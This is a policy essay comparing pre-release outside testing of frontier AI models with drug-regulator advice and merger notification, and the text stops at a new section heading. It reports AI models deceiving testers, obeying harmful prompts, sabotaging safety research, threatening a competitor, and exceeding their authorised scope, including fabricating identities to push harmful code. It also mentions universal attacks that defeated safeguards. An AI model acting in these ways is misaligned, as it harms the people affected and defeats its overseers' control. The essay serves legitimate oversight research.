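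While investigating, Anthropic found that it had accidentally left out the only training dataset that contained harmful system prompts. It doesn't believe this was the sole cause, and it had to change its training in several other ways. It reports that the final model very rarely obeys such prompts, and generally only when the tester has also written a long opening to the model's answer.

Nobody appears to have checked this with Apollo's tests before the release, and Anthropic says it has no results from them for the final model. Its own automated tests of similar scenarios led it to believe that the model now behaved roughly like others already in use. In an Effective Altruism Forum discussion titled *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*, one writer called the decision not to hire Apollo again strange, but thought that companies that never admit such risks are far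 worse.

Apollo advised against deploying the snapshot, and Anthropic retrained the model before releasing it. But Anthropic says that Apollo's findings "largely mirrored" what its own staff had seen in the same snapshot. It gives no date for Apollo's report or for the discovery of the missing dataset, so it is unclear which came first. It also doesn't say that it planned to release this snapshot, one of several it tested during training. Apollo's advice could therefore have been right without changing the launch plan.

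Anthropic would probably have repaired the fault without Apollo. In one of Anthropic's own tests, an early snapshot agreed to look for weapons-grade nuclear material on the dark web, which would be hard for a safety team to overlook. Apollo may have had more effect on how thorough the repair was, since Anthropic knew it would have to explain its response to Apollo's written recommendation not to deploy. That is only a guess. A second round of Apollo's tests would at least have shown whether the repair worked.

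Outsiders also contributed to the choice of safeguards. Anthropic released Opus 4 under stricter safeguards, called ASL-3, because it could not rule out that the model had crossed the company's threshold for help with weapons of mass destruction. Several outside testers had told the company that Opus 4 performed "qualitatively differently" from any model they had tested. Anthropic lists their opinion alongside its own results, such as the model's stronger performance on tasks about acquiring viruses. The company's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer made the decision. Anthropic clearly considered the testers' opinion, but its own results might have been enough to lead to the same decision.

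### The review of OpenAI's open-weight tests

OpenAI kept a much better record for gpt-oss-120b, the larger of two open-weight models it released on 5 August 2025. *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* (2025) describes the experiments under review. OpenAI trained the model, as a malicious user might, to be as capable as possible in dangerous areas of biology and hacking.

OpenAI asked METR, the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang to criticise the method. The reviewers received an early draft of the paper, details of the training data and results from an older model, o4-mini. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) also mentions a one-hour question session with the researchers who wrote the paper. In October, METR (2025) published its own count of the adopted recommendations, which differs slightly from OpenAI's.

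| Recommendations | Made | Adopted | Who counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| All reviewers | 22 | 11 | OpenAI |
| All reviewers, high urgency only | 12 | 9 | OpenAI |
| METR | 17 | 9 | OpenAI, according to METR |
| METR | 17 | 8 | METR |
| METR, high urgency only | 6 | 5, and one in part | METR |

The adopted recommendations led to extra work as well as clearer wording. OpenAI added biology protocols to the training data after another model had deliberately inserted errors into them. It built a new test of laboratory troubleshooting from procedures not available online. It also separated questions the model refused from those it couldn't answer.

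OpenAI gave reasons for rejecting the other three high-urgency items. It expected to gain little from giving the model several attempts at every test and keeping the best one. It kept ProtocolQA, a biology test that a reviewer wanted to drop from the criteria, because no other test provided the same information. It also thought a proposed comparison with closed models' refusals would reveal little.

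This is the strongest evidence in any of the cases that reviewers influenced the tests themselves. A draft existed before the review, the changes match particular recommendations, and the two sides' counts nearly agree. However, there is no public comparison of the draft and published papers, which an outsider would need in order to see what the review changed. METR had originally referred to differences between the two versions when describing OpenAI's response on its danger thresholds, but it removed the reference at the request of OpenAI, which treats drafts as confidential. METR says its conclusions did not change.

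The evidence about the release decision is much weaker. OpenAI asked for testing recommendations that it could carry out within 14 business days, and METR did not assess whether releasing the weights was a good idea. These limits probably also raised the share of recommendations that OpenAI adopted, since they ruled out the most demanding proposals in advance. Brundage and colleagues recommend nearly the opposite for audits, with outsiders free to set their own criteria and change the scope as problems emerge.

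Outsiders also don't know what result would have stopped the release. METR asked for clear criteria for classifying a model as "High" capability, the level that requires extra safeguards. OpenAI replied that it used a holistic process, and later said it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry but did not share them. A threshold published beforehand could have served as the dated plan. If the improved tests had then put the model above it, anyone could have seen that the review mattered. In the end, OpenAI's safety advisory group concluded that even the maliciously trained version did not reach "High" in either field.

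A better test can also make a model look safer. METR reports that an earlier version of ProtocolQA had overestimated performance, so OpenAI corrected it and retested all the models. METR had paid particular attention to this test because it was the only one of four biology evaluations on which o3, a previous OpenAI model, had not beaten the experts.

SecureBio's own testing, by contrast, found that the maliciously trained gpt-oss-120b generally did better on biological tasks than DeepSeek R1. R1 was the most capable open-weight model available for comparison at the time, though it had not received the same malicious training. The comparison mattered because OpenAI also wanted to know whether its release would significantly increase the biological abilities of open models in general.

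Two open models, Qwen 3 Thinking and Kimi K2, came out while the work was going on. OpenAI compared them with gpt-oss-120b, found them competitive, and concluded that its model would not significantly advance the state of the art. The two launches largely removed SecureBio's finding as a reason not to release the model.

OpenAI used outside experts more loosely for ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5. Biology specialists tried their own scenarios and scored how much the models would help a novice or an expert. OpenAI says the scores were part of its overall deployment assessment, but it doesn't say how much weight it gave them.

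### Restrictions that developers attribute to their own judgement

Developers have also restricted models without crediting reviewers. On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced that it would not make Claude Mythos Preview generally available, and it instead gave the model to roughly 50 partners for defensive security work. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) attributes the decision to the company's own testing, in which the model found and exploited unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers. It adds in a footnote that the company's safety framework did not require the restriction. Staff had been using an early version since 24 February, which gave them six weeks before the announcement to see what it could do.

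Government organisations and private groups outside Anthropic also tested the model before the announcement, and Anthropic says it took their results into account in its overall risk assessment. In one set of outside tests, an early snapshot completed a simulated attack on a company network that would take an expert more than ten hours, which no other frontier model had done. It failed to complete an attack on a simulated industrial network and found no new way out of a properly configured sandbox.

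These results are a good reason to be careful with the model, but Anthropic doesn't cite them as its reason for restricting it, and flaws in real operating systems are stronger evidence of danger than simulations. MeriTalk's *Anthropic Limits Release of New AI Model Over Cyber Concerns* reports that Anthropic had also been discussing the model's abilities with US officials. Those officials may have encouraged the restriction, but the company had early and convincing evidence of its own and would probably have made the same choice without outside review.

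Reviewers may have had more effect on the model's behaviour. Outside testers gave two successive versions a task in which an AI agent had already begun to undermine safety research. The earlier version continued the sabotage in 12% of cases and the later one in 7%, compared with 3% for Claude Opus 4.6. The reviewers tested both versions and so could show an improvement, which no one did with Apollo's tests of Opus 4, but they could not show what had caused it. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* discusses UK AISI's findings from tests of this kind.

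Another reviewer, Andon Labs, tested an earlier version but never the final one. Andon has models compete at running simulated vending machines, and it found the earlier version much more aggressive than its predecessors. The model made one competitor depend on it for supplies and then threatened to cut off the supply. Anthropic says it regrets being unable to give Andon the final model.

Outsiders may also have influenced how access widened. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced on 2 June that about 150 more organisations would join, "following" several weeks of close work with the existing partners, the security industry, open-source maintainers and the US government. Anthropic gives the order of events but does not claim that this work led to the expansion.

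In a passage quoted by the blogger Simon Willison, Anthropic said that before releasing such models generally, it needed safeguards that could detect and block their most dangerous outputs. Reviewers could help test whether it had met that condition. UK AISI and others attacked Fable 5's safeguards that spring. A universal attack would have been strong evidence that Anthropic had not yet met the condition, but they didn't find one.

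OpenAI's limits on GPT-6 Astra also followed the company's own assessment. On 7 August 2026 it said it could not rule out that the unreleased model had reached "Critical", a cyber level in its safety framework that none of its earlier models had. On 1 September it confirmed in a post called *Path to Astra* that the model was at that level. Axios reported that only a small group of testers would get the full cyber features. OpenAI began the rollout two days later, and the public version refuses advanced hacking requests.

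UK AISI tested a pre-release version of Astra with OpenAI's cyber classifiers switched off and reported its results on 28 September, more than three weeks after the rollout began. According to The Next Web, Astra completed a supply-chain attack (one that reaches its victims through software they rely on) against targets outside its assignment in 29.2% of simulated runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

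The finding was published late, but OpenAI may have known about it earlier, because reviewers often report privately first. Even if OpenAI had known in August, the finding would be a poor explanation for the limits, because they deal with customers who ask for help with hacking, whereas UK AISI had measured attacks that nobody requested.

Late in September, Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope. UK AISI had measured much the same fault in its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra. If UK AISI had warned OpenAI privately, staff might have learned from the warning what to look for in the new model. But OpenAI already had a good reason to look, because its agents had broken into Hugging Face in July.

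GPT-6.1 Astra comes closer than most cases to having all four pieces of evidence: a planned launch month, a finding, a changed plan and a reported reason. But the finding came from OpenAI's own tests. Developers sometimes give up a planned launch because of what their own staff discover, so a large change alone does not show that outsiders were involved. OpenAI may also have expected outsiders to find the fault if it launched the model, in which case they influenced the decision without testing the model.

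### The release cases compared

The table covers the releases discussed so far in which outsiders had or sought early access, or in which a developer or government restricted the model. The last column rates the public evidence that early reviewers caused the change, regardless of how important the change was. "Strong" means a known finding or request led to a matching change. "Moderate" means the developer credits reviewers or responded to them, but important details are missing. "Weak" means another explanation is at least as likely.

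| Release | Early access | Finding | Change | Who decided | Evidence that reviewers caused it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | Apollo, early snapshot | Frequent deception; advice not to deploy | Anthropic retrained the model | Anthropic | Weak: staff had seen much the same |
| Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 (2025) | UK AISI and CAISI, several versions of the classifiers | Weaknesses, including a universal attack | Patches and restructured safeguards | Anthropic | Moderate: no dates for the repairs |
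| Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5 (2025) | Outside evaluators, a week or less | Sonnet 4.5 may have recognised Apollo's tests | None reported | Anthropic | None |
| ChatGPT Agent (July 2025) | UK AISI, about two months, starting with an older model; FAR.AI, two weeks | Seven universal attacks; three partial ones | Patches for the seven | OpenAI | Strong for safeguards; none for date or customers |
| gpt-oss (August 2025) | METR, SecureBio and Kang, draft methods and results | 22 recommendations | OpenAI adopted 11 | OpenAI | Strong for the tests; none for the release |
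| GPT-5 (August 2025) | UK AISI; METR, three weeks | Further weaknesses in safeguards; METR thought severe risks unlikely | Some repairs | OpenAI | Moderate: no dates for the repairs |
| Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) | Government bodies and private testers | Strong hacking ability | Access for about 50 partners only | Anthropic | Weak: Anthropic cites its own tests |
| GPT-5.5 (April 2026) | UK AISI | Universal attack after six hours' work | Several updates to safeguards | OpenAI | Moderate: UK AISI could not verify the final repair |
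| Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 (June 2026) | US government, UK AISI and private testers | No universal attack on Fable 5 before launch; Amazon reported a bypass afterwards | Withdrawal, then a new classifier | US government ordered limits; Anthropic withdrew both models | None for early access: the change followed Amazon's report |
| GPT-5.6 (June 2026) | US government | "Mythos-like" ability | Selected partners first; public launch 13 days later | OpenAI, at the government's request | Strong for the request; no published fault explains the wait |
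| Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber (July 2026) | US government | None published | None reported | Google | None |
| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | UK AISI, pre-release version | Unrequested supply-chain attacks | Limits on cyber features | OpenAI | Weak: the limits address another danger |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) | None for UK AISI | None from UK AISI | None reported | Anthropic | None |
| GPT-6.1 Astra (planned for October 2026) | Not known | Internal tests found that it exceeded its authorised scope | OpenAI shelved the public release | OpenAI | Weak: the reported finding was internal |
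| Gemini 4 Argon (September 2026) | US government and trusted partners | None published | Cyber defenders first, with no date for general release | Google | Weak: Google presents it as its own choice |

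## Early contact with regulators that approve drugs and mergers

About fifteen AI releases are too few for statistical analysis, and the developers wrote most of the record. Drug and merger regulators have handled thousands of cases, so researchers can compare companies that took early advice or gave early notice with companies that didn't. Unlike UK AISI and CAISI, these regulators can also block a product or deal, or go to court to block it.

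### Advice before a company applies to sell a drug

A company that wants to sell a new medicine throughout the European Union usually applies to the European Medicines Agency (EMA). The agency's committee on human medicines weighs the medicine's benefits against its risks and gives a positive or negative opinion.

Years before it applies for approval, the company can pay the EMA for "scientific advice" on how to test the drug. It might ask which outcome the main trial should measure, or whether the comparison group should get a placebo or an existing treatment. According to Regnström (2017), in *Scientific advice and its impact on marketing authorisation application reviews*, a working party of up to 36 specialists, some of whom also sit on the committee, prepares the answer, and the committee approves it, within 40 to 70 days. The advice is not legally binding, but it reflects the standards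 of evidence that the committee will later apply. The advisers comment on the company's plans and don't assess trial results in advance.

The FDA offers similar meetings in the United States. A company can talk to its staff before the first trials in people, after the mid-stage trials, and before it applies for approval. Both agencies encourage companies to seek advice early, according to FDAnews' *Scientific Advice Adherence Reduces Approval Time by Months, Analysis Shows*.

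In 2016, 27% of requests to the EMA concerned medicines in mid-stage trials and 56% concerned medicines in phase III, the large trials on which approval usually depends. Many companies therefore contact the agency while they can still change those large trials. AI developers, by contrast, usually bring in outside testers when a model is nearly finished.

### Companies that followed the advice and companies that didn't

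Two studies, both by EMA staff, link this advice to approval. The first, by Regnström, Koenig and colleagues, covered 188 applications that reached an outcome between 2004 and 2007. The researchers checked whether a company's main trials followed the advice on the primary outcome measure, the comparison treatment and the statistical methods. EMA's *Performance of the Agency’s scientific procedures* (2010) reprints the study's main results.

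Hofer and colleagues (2015), in *Impact of scientific advice from the European Medicines Agency*, looked at the same three matters in 118 applications from 2008 to 2012. They also recorded whether the EMA had found the company's original design acceptable. Both studies count an application that the company withdrew as a failure.

| Period | What the company did | Approved | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
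| 2004–2007 | Followed the advice | 38 of 39 | 97% |
| 2004–2007 | Did not follow it | 6 of 20 | 30% |
| 2004–2007 | Had no advice on the three matters | 93 of 129 | 72% |
| 2008–2012 | Kept a design that the EMA had accepted | 32 of 38 | 84% |
| 2008–2012 | Changed an unacceptable design as advised | 43 of 50 | 86% |
| 2008–2012 | Did not change an unacceptable design as advised | 12 of 29 | 41% |

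The differences are very large, but they don't show that the advice caused the approvals. Better-prepared companies may be more likely to follow advice and also more likely to succeed for other reasons. In the first study, the EMA approved 89% of applications from large companies and 48% from small ones. Among companies that received advice, 84% of the large ones followed it, compared with 25% of the small ones. A large company can afford the trial the EMA wants, but it also has experienced staff and perhaps a better drug.

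Asking for advice made no visible difference by itself. The approval rate was 72% for companies that had asked and 73% for those that hadn't. This may be because companies ask about harder cases. They sought advice on 48% of biological medicines but only 16% of products based on known substances, which the EMA approved more often. If so, the advice may have brought difficult products up to the average. Or the advice may have helped nobody and only separated the companies that could run a good trial from those that couldn't.

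The researchers also ran a deliberately pessimistic check. Ten companies had received advice only on other matters, and the researchers counted the six that succeeded as ignoring the advice and the four that failed as following it. This narrowed the gap in approval rates to 88% for companies that followed advice and 46% for those that ignored it. After adjustment for company size, companies that ignored advice still had only about a quarter of the odds of approval that companies had if they never asked. Companies that followed advice had about 1.7 times the odds of those that never asked, but the margin of error ran from 0.6 to 4.9, so they may have gained nothing. The safer conclusion is that a company is less likely to win approval if it ignores an objection from the regulator that will decide its case.

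Hofer and colleagues provide better evidence that the advice changed what companies did. The EMA found 79 of the 118 designs unacceptable, and the companies changed 50 of those as advised. The products with these 50 revised designs did as well as those whose designs had been acceptable from the start. If good preparation alone explained the results, companies that began with a poor design should have done worse. Still, a company willing to pay for a different trial may also be richer, or more confident in its drug, than one that refuses.

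The timing of the request may have mattered too. Companies that asked before their main trials followed the advice in 70 of 90 cases (78%), while those that asked during the trials followed it in 18 of 28 (64%). That fits the argument that late advice is harder to accept, although with only 28 late cases the difference could easily be due to chance.

Applications that followed the advice also took an average of 367 days, compared with 428 for the others, and drew about half as many major objections. But EMA's report also covers 49 applications in 2009 to sell an existing drug for a new use, and the committee raised major objections to 11 of the 13 that had prior advice and 22 of the 36 that didn't. That difference may also be due to chance, but it doesn't suggest that advice prevented objections.

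Some of the link between advice and approval exists because the same committee approves the advice and judges the application. If the committee says that a trial must measure survival and later rejects a trial that didn't, it is being consistent. The company has paid for a fairly reliable forecast of the committee's decision, but patients benefit only if the committee's standards are good. The French medical journal Prescrire objects to this use of private advice. *EMA's opaque advice to drug companies* (2018), an editorial in Prescrire International, argues that a public agency should set its standards through detailed public guidelines.

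### How often the FDA overrules its advisers

In its role, UK AISI is more like an FDA advisory committee than the FDA itself. These committees are panels of outside experts who discuss a product in public and vote on a question from the agency, which then makes its own decision.

*Association Between Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committee Recommendations and Agency Actions* (Zhang et al., 2019) examined 376 committee meetings with votes between 2008 and 2015. In 22% of cases the agency did not follow the committee, according to Fierce Biotech's *FDA goes against AdComm votes 22% of the time, study finds*, and such disagreements were rarer when the committee was united.

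The FDA resisted committee advice most on safety measures. RAPS, a professional society for people who work in medical regulation, reports that 27 of the meetings concerned such measures and that the FDA departed from the committee's advice after 13 of them. In 12 of those cases the agency did less than the committee wanted, usually by failing to act within a year. Media coverage and committee members' conflicts of interest had no detectable effect on how often the two disagreed.

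*Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making* (Daval, Teng and colleagues, 2023) later found closer agreement. It covered 409 meetings on human drugs from 2010 to 2021, and 88% of the FDA's actions matched the vote.

The two studies differ on whether the FDA or its committees were stricter about approvals. Zhang and colleagues found that when they disagreed, the FDA tended to be less willing than its committees to approve new products. But *Factors influencing FDA drug approval decisions beyond clinical trial evidence*, a review of this research, reports that Daval and colleagues found the FDA approving more drugs than its committees recommended, particularly after negative votes. The studies cover different years and products, which may explain part of the difference.

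An agreement rate of 78% or 88% overstates the committees' influence. Committee members and FDA staff read the same trial results, so they would often agree even if the FDA ignored the vote. The agency also chooses most of the questions it sends to a committee, and it has been sending fewer. It seldom consulted a committee again before approving a drug that had received a negative vote.

The safety votes are probably the best guide to what happens when an AI tester recommends restricting a model that people already use. The FDA followed such advice only about half the time, even though it earns nothing from the drugs. A developer would lose revenue by restricting its model, so it might follow similar advice less often. However, a developer can repair a filter in a day, and a drug company can't change a molecule that quickly.

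### The duty to announce a merger

American law lets the government challenge mergers that harm competition. Until the late 1970s, many companies merged quietly, then fought in court for years while combining their businesses. This made them hard to separate, a problem lawyers call "unscrambling an egg." Stapp (2019), in *New Paper Reveals “Stealth” Consolidation But Competitive Effects Remain Hidden*, recalls that the government's case against El Paso Natural Gas, which had bought its only potential rival in one market, lasted 17 years and went to the Supreme Court seven times.

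Congress passed the Hart-Scott-Rodino Act in 1976. Companies planning a merger above a certain size must notify the Federal Trade Commission and the Justice Department, then wait 10 to 30 days before completing it, according to Wollmann's *Strategic announcements of nonreportable mergers*. The act gives officials time to review a deal, and if necessary challenge it, while the companies are still separate, but it doesn't change which mergers are legal.

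### What happened when smaller mergers no longer needed notice

The act originally exempted deals worth less than about $15 million. In February 2001 an amendment raised the limit to $50 million, and thousands of companies no longer had to notify the agencies before merging. The agencies could still challenge these deals under the same legal test if they heard about them, so the change comes close to a natural experiment on early notice.

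Wollmann (2019), in *Stealth Consolidation*, used it to study mergers from 1994 to 2011. A simple before-and-after comparison would have been misleading, since the number of mergers rises and falls with the economy. He therefore compared newly exempt deals with larger ones that still needed notice. Within each group he also compared mergers between competitors (companies with the same industry code) with all other mergers, which seldom worry antitrust officials. If ΔC is the change in mergers between competitors and ΔN the change in other mergers, then:

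effect of the exemption = (ΔC − ΔN) for newly exempt deals − (ΔC − ΔN) for larger deals

The second comparison addresses the objection that companies merged more because they had less paperwork. The exemption removed the paperwork for all small mergers, but only competitors that merged had much reason to fear an investigation.

The table gives yearly averages from Wollmann's *Online Appendix to “Stealth Consolidation”* (2018).

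| Yearly average | 1994–2000 | 2002–2011 |
|---|---|---|
| Notifications of newly exempt deals | 1,732 | 5 |
| Investigations of newly exempt deals | 160 | 12 |
| Investigations of larger deals | 286 | 250 |
| Newly exempt mergers | 2,128 | 1,595 |
| Mergers blocked, all sizes | 13 | 9 |

Newly exempt mergers declined overall because the boom of the late 1990s had ended, and larger mergers declined too. But mergers between competitors held up much better than the rest. Wollmann estimates that the exemption led to about 324 more of them a year. His estimate falls to 235 without deals above $150 million, and to 241 without software companies.

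Before the change, the agencies blocked only 13 mergers of any size a year, though they also made companies restructure others. Even if they had stopped all 160 small deals they investigated each year, that would account for only half of the 324 extra mergers. Wollmann concludes that nearly all the extra mergers were deals that companies would not have attempted before.

Stapp accepts that the exemption increased merger activity but disputes its implications. Industry codes are much broader than real markets, so two companies with the same code may never compete for a customer. In a set of 80 price-fixing indictments, mostly from the 1970s, the industry was at least 100 times the size of the affected market in 52. Stapp also notes that Wollmann's data can't show whether the extra mergers were harmful, and he suggests that companies may have switched from larger targets to smaller ones.

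Broad codes make the estimate less precise, but they don't explain why these mergers became relatively more common just after 2001. The switching explanation is also doubtful, since mergers between competitors above the limit didn't decline noticeably relative to other large mergers. Stapp's point about harm was fair in 2019, but Wollmann has since answered it for one industry.

Wollmann's *How to Get Away with Merger* studies kidney dialysis, where patients need treatment several times a week and so depend on nearby clinics. About 4,000 clinics changed owners between 1996 and 2017, and companies had to report only around half of these purchases. When a reported purchase would have left a local market highly concentrated, the Federal Trade Commission made the buyer give up the clinic in almost 90% of cases. It almost never did so when the purchase was unreported. After unreported purchases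 that greatly reduced local competition, the patient survival rate fell by 2 percentage points from 86%, and the share of patients who went to hospital rose by 4 points from 64%.

*The Hart-Scott-Rodino Act at Fifty*, a later study, also links the 2001 amendment to more deals within the same industry. It finds very different patterns in manufacturing and services, so the dialysis results may not be typical.

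Companies that no longer had to notify officials also told the public less. Wollmann's *Strategic announcements* examines deals whose price the companies kept private. After 2001 these deals became almost 50% more common relative to deals with a published price, and mergers between competitors increased among them too. Law firms had been warning clients that an announcement could draw the agencies' attention to a merger they would otherwise miss.

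### How a power to refuse works before anyone uses it

A regulator that can stop a deal influences companies mostly when they decide whether to propose it. The following figures are invented. Suppose a merger would earn two companies $10 million if they completed it, and that arranging it costs $2 million whether or not it goes through. If *q* is the chance that the regulator stops it, the companies will try only if:

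(1 − *q*) × $10 million > $2 million, which means *q* < 0.8

Suppose that 100 pairs of companies are considering mergers that would harm their customers. If the regulator would stop 90% of such mergers, none of the companies will bother to propose one, and the regulator will refuse none. If budget cuts reduce its success rate to 10%, all 100 pairs will propose their mergers, and the regulator will stop ten and miss 90. The weaker regulator would therefore look busier and tougher if it were judged by its refusals.

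Drug applications show the same effect in a milder form. A company that changes its trial after talking to the EMA never submits the trial that the committee would have rejected. Many companies also withdraw their applications before a formal refusal. According to EMA's report, 20 applications from small and medium-sized companies failed between December 2005 and the end of 2009. The companies withdrew 16 of them, and the other four received a negative opinion.

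For this to work well, companies must be able to estimate *q*, and they must expect the regulator to hear about their plans in time. The 2001 amendment removed that expectation for small mergers. If companies can't estimate *q*, a power to refuse can do damage, because a company with a harmless but unusual product may abandon it for fear of an unpredictable official, and that loss wouldn't appear in the statistics either.

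### What carries over to AI

| | Medicines in the EU | Mergers in the US | Frontier models in Britain and the US |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed standard | Benefits must outweigh risks, on evidence from trials that the company can discuss beforehand | Harm to competition, which officials assess case by case | None for catastrophic risks; developers set their own thresholds |
| Length of review | Median of 392 days in 2009, about half of it spent waiting for the company's answers | 10 to 30 days' initial wait | Usually days to three weeks; up to 30 days under the US order |
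| Cost of waiting | No sales, and patients go without a useful drug | Financing and staff remain uncertain | Rivals may overtake the model within months |
| Ease of recall | The drug can leave the market, but some patients may already have come to harm | Very hard once the businesses have combined | Quick for a model on the developer's servers; impossible for open weights |

The merger evidence fits the United States better than Britain. After 2001 the American agencies kept their power over small mergers but seldom learned of them in time to use it. Similarly, the US government has shown with Fable 5 that it can use export controls against a model, but it depends on developers' cooperation for early access. If developers stopped cooperating, officials could still act, but more often after release. Wollmann's results suggest that developers would then also take more of the risks that officials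 had been likely to object to.

In Britain, UK AISI gets early notice of many models but has no power to stop any of them. The merger studies do not show that notice alone would deter anyone. British ministers who cite merger control as a reason for early access would have to explain what consequences a developer would face if the tests went badly.

The biggest obstacle to copying either system for AI is the lack of clear standards. Before two dialysis companies merge, their lawyers can calculate the market shares and predict fairly well whether officials will object. A drug company can ask the EMA directly what it will require. An AI developer has no comparable standard for catastrophic risk, so it can't design its next model to meet one.

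The government could give developers early advice on narrower questions, such as how it would apply a rule against launching a model while a known universal attack still works. Developers would then have a reason to look for such attacks months before launch, much as drug companies redesign trials after early advice, and the government might rarely have to object. The advice would be even more useful if the people who gave it later applied the rule too, as at the EMA, but engineers might then be less open with them about faults.

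A review as long as the EMA's would be hard to apply to AI. If a 392-day review had begun when OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it would have ended about when the company began rolling out GPT-6 Astra. The short wait for mergers looks more practical, and its effects suggest that a brief delay can matter a great deal if the authority can then act. But merger officials start with documents and market shares, while AI testers have to run experiments, so a 30-day wait would work best if the testers had already seen earlier versions of the model.

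Merger law requires advance notice mainly because a completed merger is hard to undo. That reason is even stronger for open-weight models. It is weaker for models on the developer's own servers, which the developer can recall, although a recall can't undo a cyberattack already carried out with a model's help.

The drug studies also point to a problem with measuring the effect of early access on AI releases. If developers that gave testers two months had fewer accidents than those that gave one week, the longer tests might be the reason, or more careful companies might have been more willing to allow them. Researchers could avoid this problem if a government suddenly changed which models needed early testing, as Congress did for mergers in 2001. Even so, Wollmann had more than 57,000 mergers to compare, while the leading AI developers together release perhaps a few dozen major models a year.

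## Who controls access, publication and the reviewers themselves

American merger officials could count on notice of every large deal because the law required it. UK AISI, CAISI and METR have no such right to access the next frontier model. A developer can withdraw access from even a well-staffed reviewer with deep access, limit what the reviewer publishes, or invite someone else. Governments can also decide whom their own institutes work with and what those institutes tell the public.

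Depending on a developer for access can discourage reviewers from publishing criticism, even if the developer has never threatened or punished a critic. Suppose, using invented figures, that a reviewer expects to test a company's next 20 models, and that publishing a harsh report would raise the reviewer's chance of being excluded from all of them by five percentage points. The reviewer would then expect to lose 0.05 × 20 = 1 test by publishing, and would have to value the report more than that test to publish it.

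### Mythos 5.1 and the British testers

Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026. The Financial Times reported that UK AISI had not received the model beforehand, although comparable American organisations had. The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* repeats the newspaper's claim that no developer had previously kept a major model from the institute before launch. That claim appears to conflict with reports that several developers gave the institute nothing in its first months, but withholding the model was a clear break with Anthropic's recent practice.

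Anthropic has not publicly explained the decision. UK AISI had been allowed to test the previous version, Mythos 5, even though the US government's review had restricted that model to selected American organisations. Those tests produced embarrassing results. According to Ticong, the institute reported in August that agents had taken 19 unauthorised actions in 10 of 122 test runs, 17 of them by Mythos 5. In one case, an agent made up identities to persuade the maintainer of a genuine open-source project to accept harmful code, but a human rejected it. The testers had deliberately turned on internet access and disabled the developers' cyber safeguards.

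There is no published evidence of retaliation, though the timing might suggest it. Anthropic told the institute that nobody outside the United States had Mythos 5.1. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, got only Mythos 5 when it began testing in September after months of talks. If Anthropic had wanted to punish the British testers, it would have had no reason to exclude every other foreign organisation as well.

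Anthropic reported that Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions in about 30% of runs in one of its simulations, down from roughly 80% for Mythos 5. UK AISI had seen Mythos 5 misbehave, so it was unusually well prepared to check independently whether Mythos 5.1 was better, but it did not run that test.

The British government avoided criticising Anthropic and pointed out that UK AISI had just tested GPT-6 Astra before its release. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher and lead author of *Frontier AI Auditing*, called the decision a "worrying precedent". Ed Newton-Rex, who campaigns on AI and creators' rights, said an institute that relies on volunteers "has no teeth" and called for mandatory testing. The Next Web reported that Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute thought any British strategy relying on UK AISI for more than two years was "unserious".

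Parliament was poorly placed to judge who was right. In January an MP asked which developers were giving the institute their latest models, and the government replied that it does not give "a running commentary" on testing, according to Parallel Parliament. On 7 September Liam Byrne (2026), in *Business and Trade Committee meeting*, complained that the institute had taken almost two months to answer his committee's request to meet. The press reported that Mythos 5.1 was missing before the institute's director, Henry de Zoete, confirmed it in a letter to the same committee that month.

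### Washington's request to test first

On 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with UK AISI until the US government had tested them. The Office of the National Cyber Director, one of the two offices that had asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6, made the request. A senior official said the government wanted to secure American systems before partners received the models, and that it made the request partly "because they're American companies". A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). Anthropic declined to comment to Politico, and OpenAI declined to comment to Bloomberg. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* linked the request to Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, which the two companies had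 launched on 22 September.

The official also told Politico that this had been the policy "with every new frontier model", which would explain the treatment of Mythos 5.1. But UK AISI tested Astra before release, so either the American testers had already finished with it or the government was not applying its policy consistently.

Testing in sequence leaves less time for the second reviewer. If a developer allows three weeks before launch and American officials use two of them, UK AISI has one week left, which is enough for its light tests and little else. If the American officials need all three weeks, UK AISI can start only after release, unless the developer postpones the launch.

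The security argument for going first is reasonable. A model that can find unknown flaws in American networks is dangerous if it leaks, and each additional group of testers slightly raises the risk of a leak. However, the British testers seem to find faults that the American ones don't. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, an article in an AI policy newsletter, points out that the published documentation for GPT-5.6, Fable 5 and Mythos 5 lists multiple vulnerabilities found by UK AISI and none found by CAISI. CAISI may report some findings only privately, so the comparison could be unfair to it. Even so, excluding UK AISI would probably leave more faults in American products, including those Americans use.

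On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had already reversed the policy and that American developers could again share models with UK AISI before release, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). The next day Narayan confirmed that the institute was testing new models and credited a recent summit with King Charles III for bringing ministers and technology executives together, according to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*. He named Gemini 4 Argon but gave no full list, so it is unclear whether the institute ever received Mythos 5.1.

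American officials had made an unpublished request and dropped it after private talks, and they could do the same again. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* describes how governments come to treat an issue as a security threat, which justifies exceptional measures and leaves decisions to a smaller group. In September that group did not include UK AISI, the institute with the most experience of testing these models.

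### CAISI under White House direction

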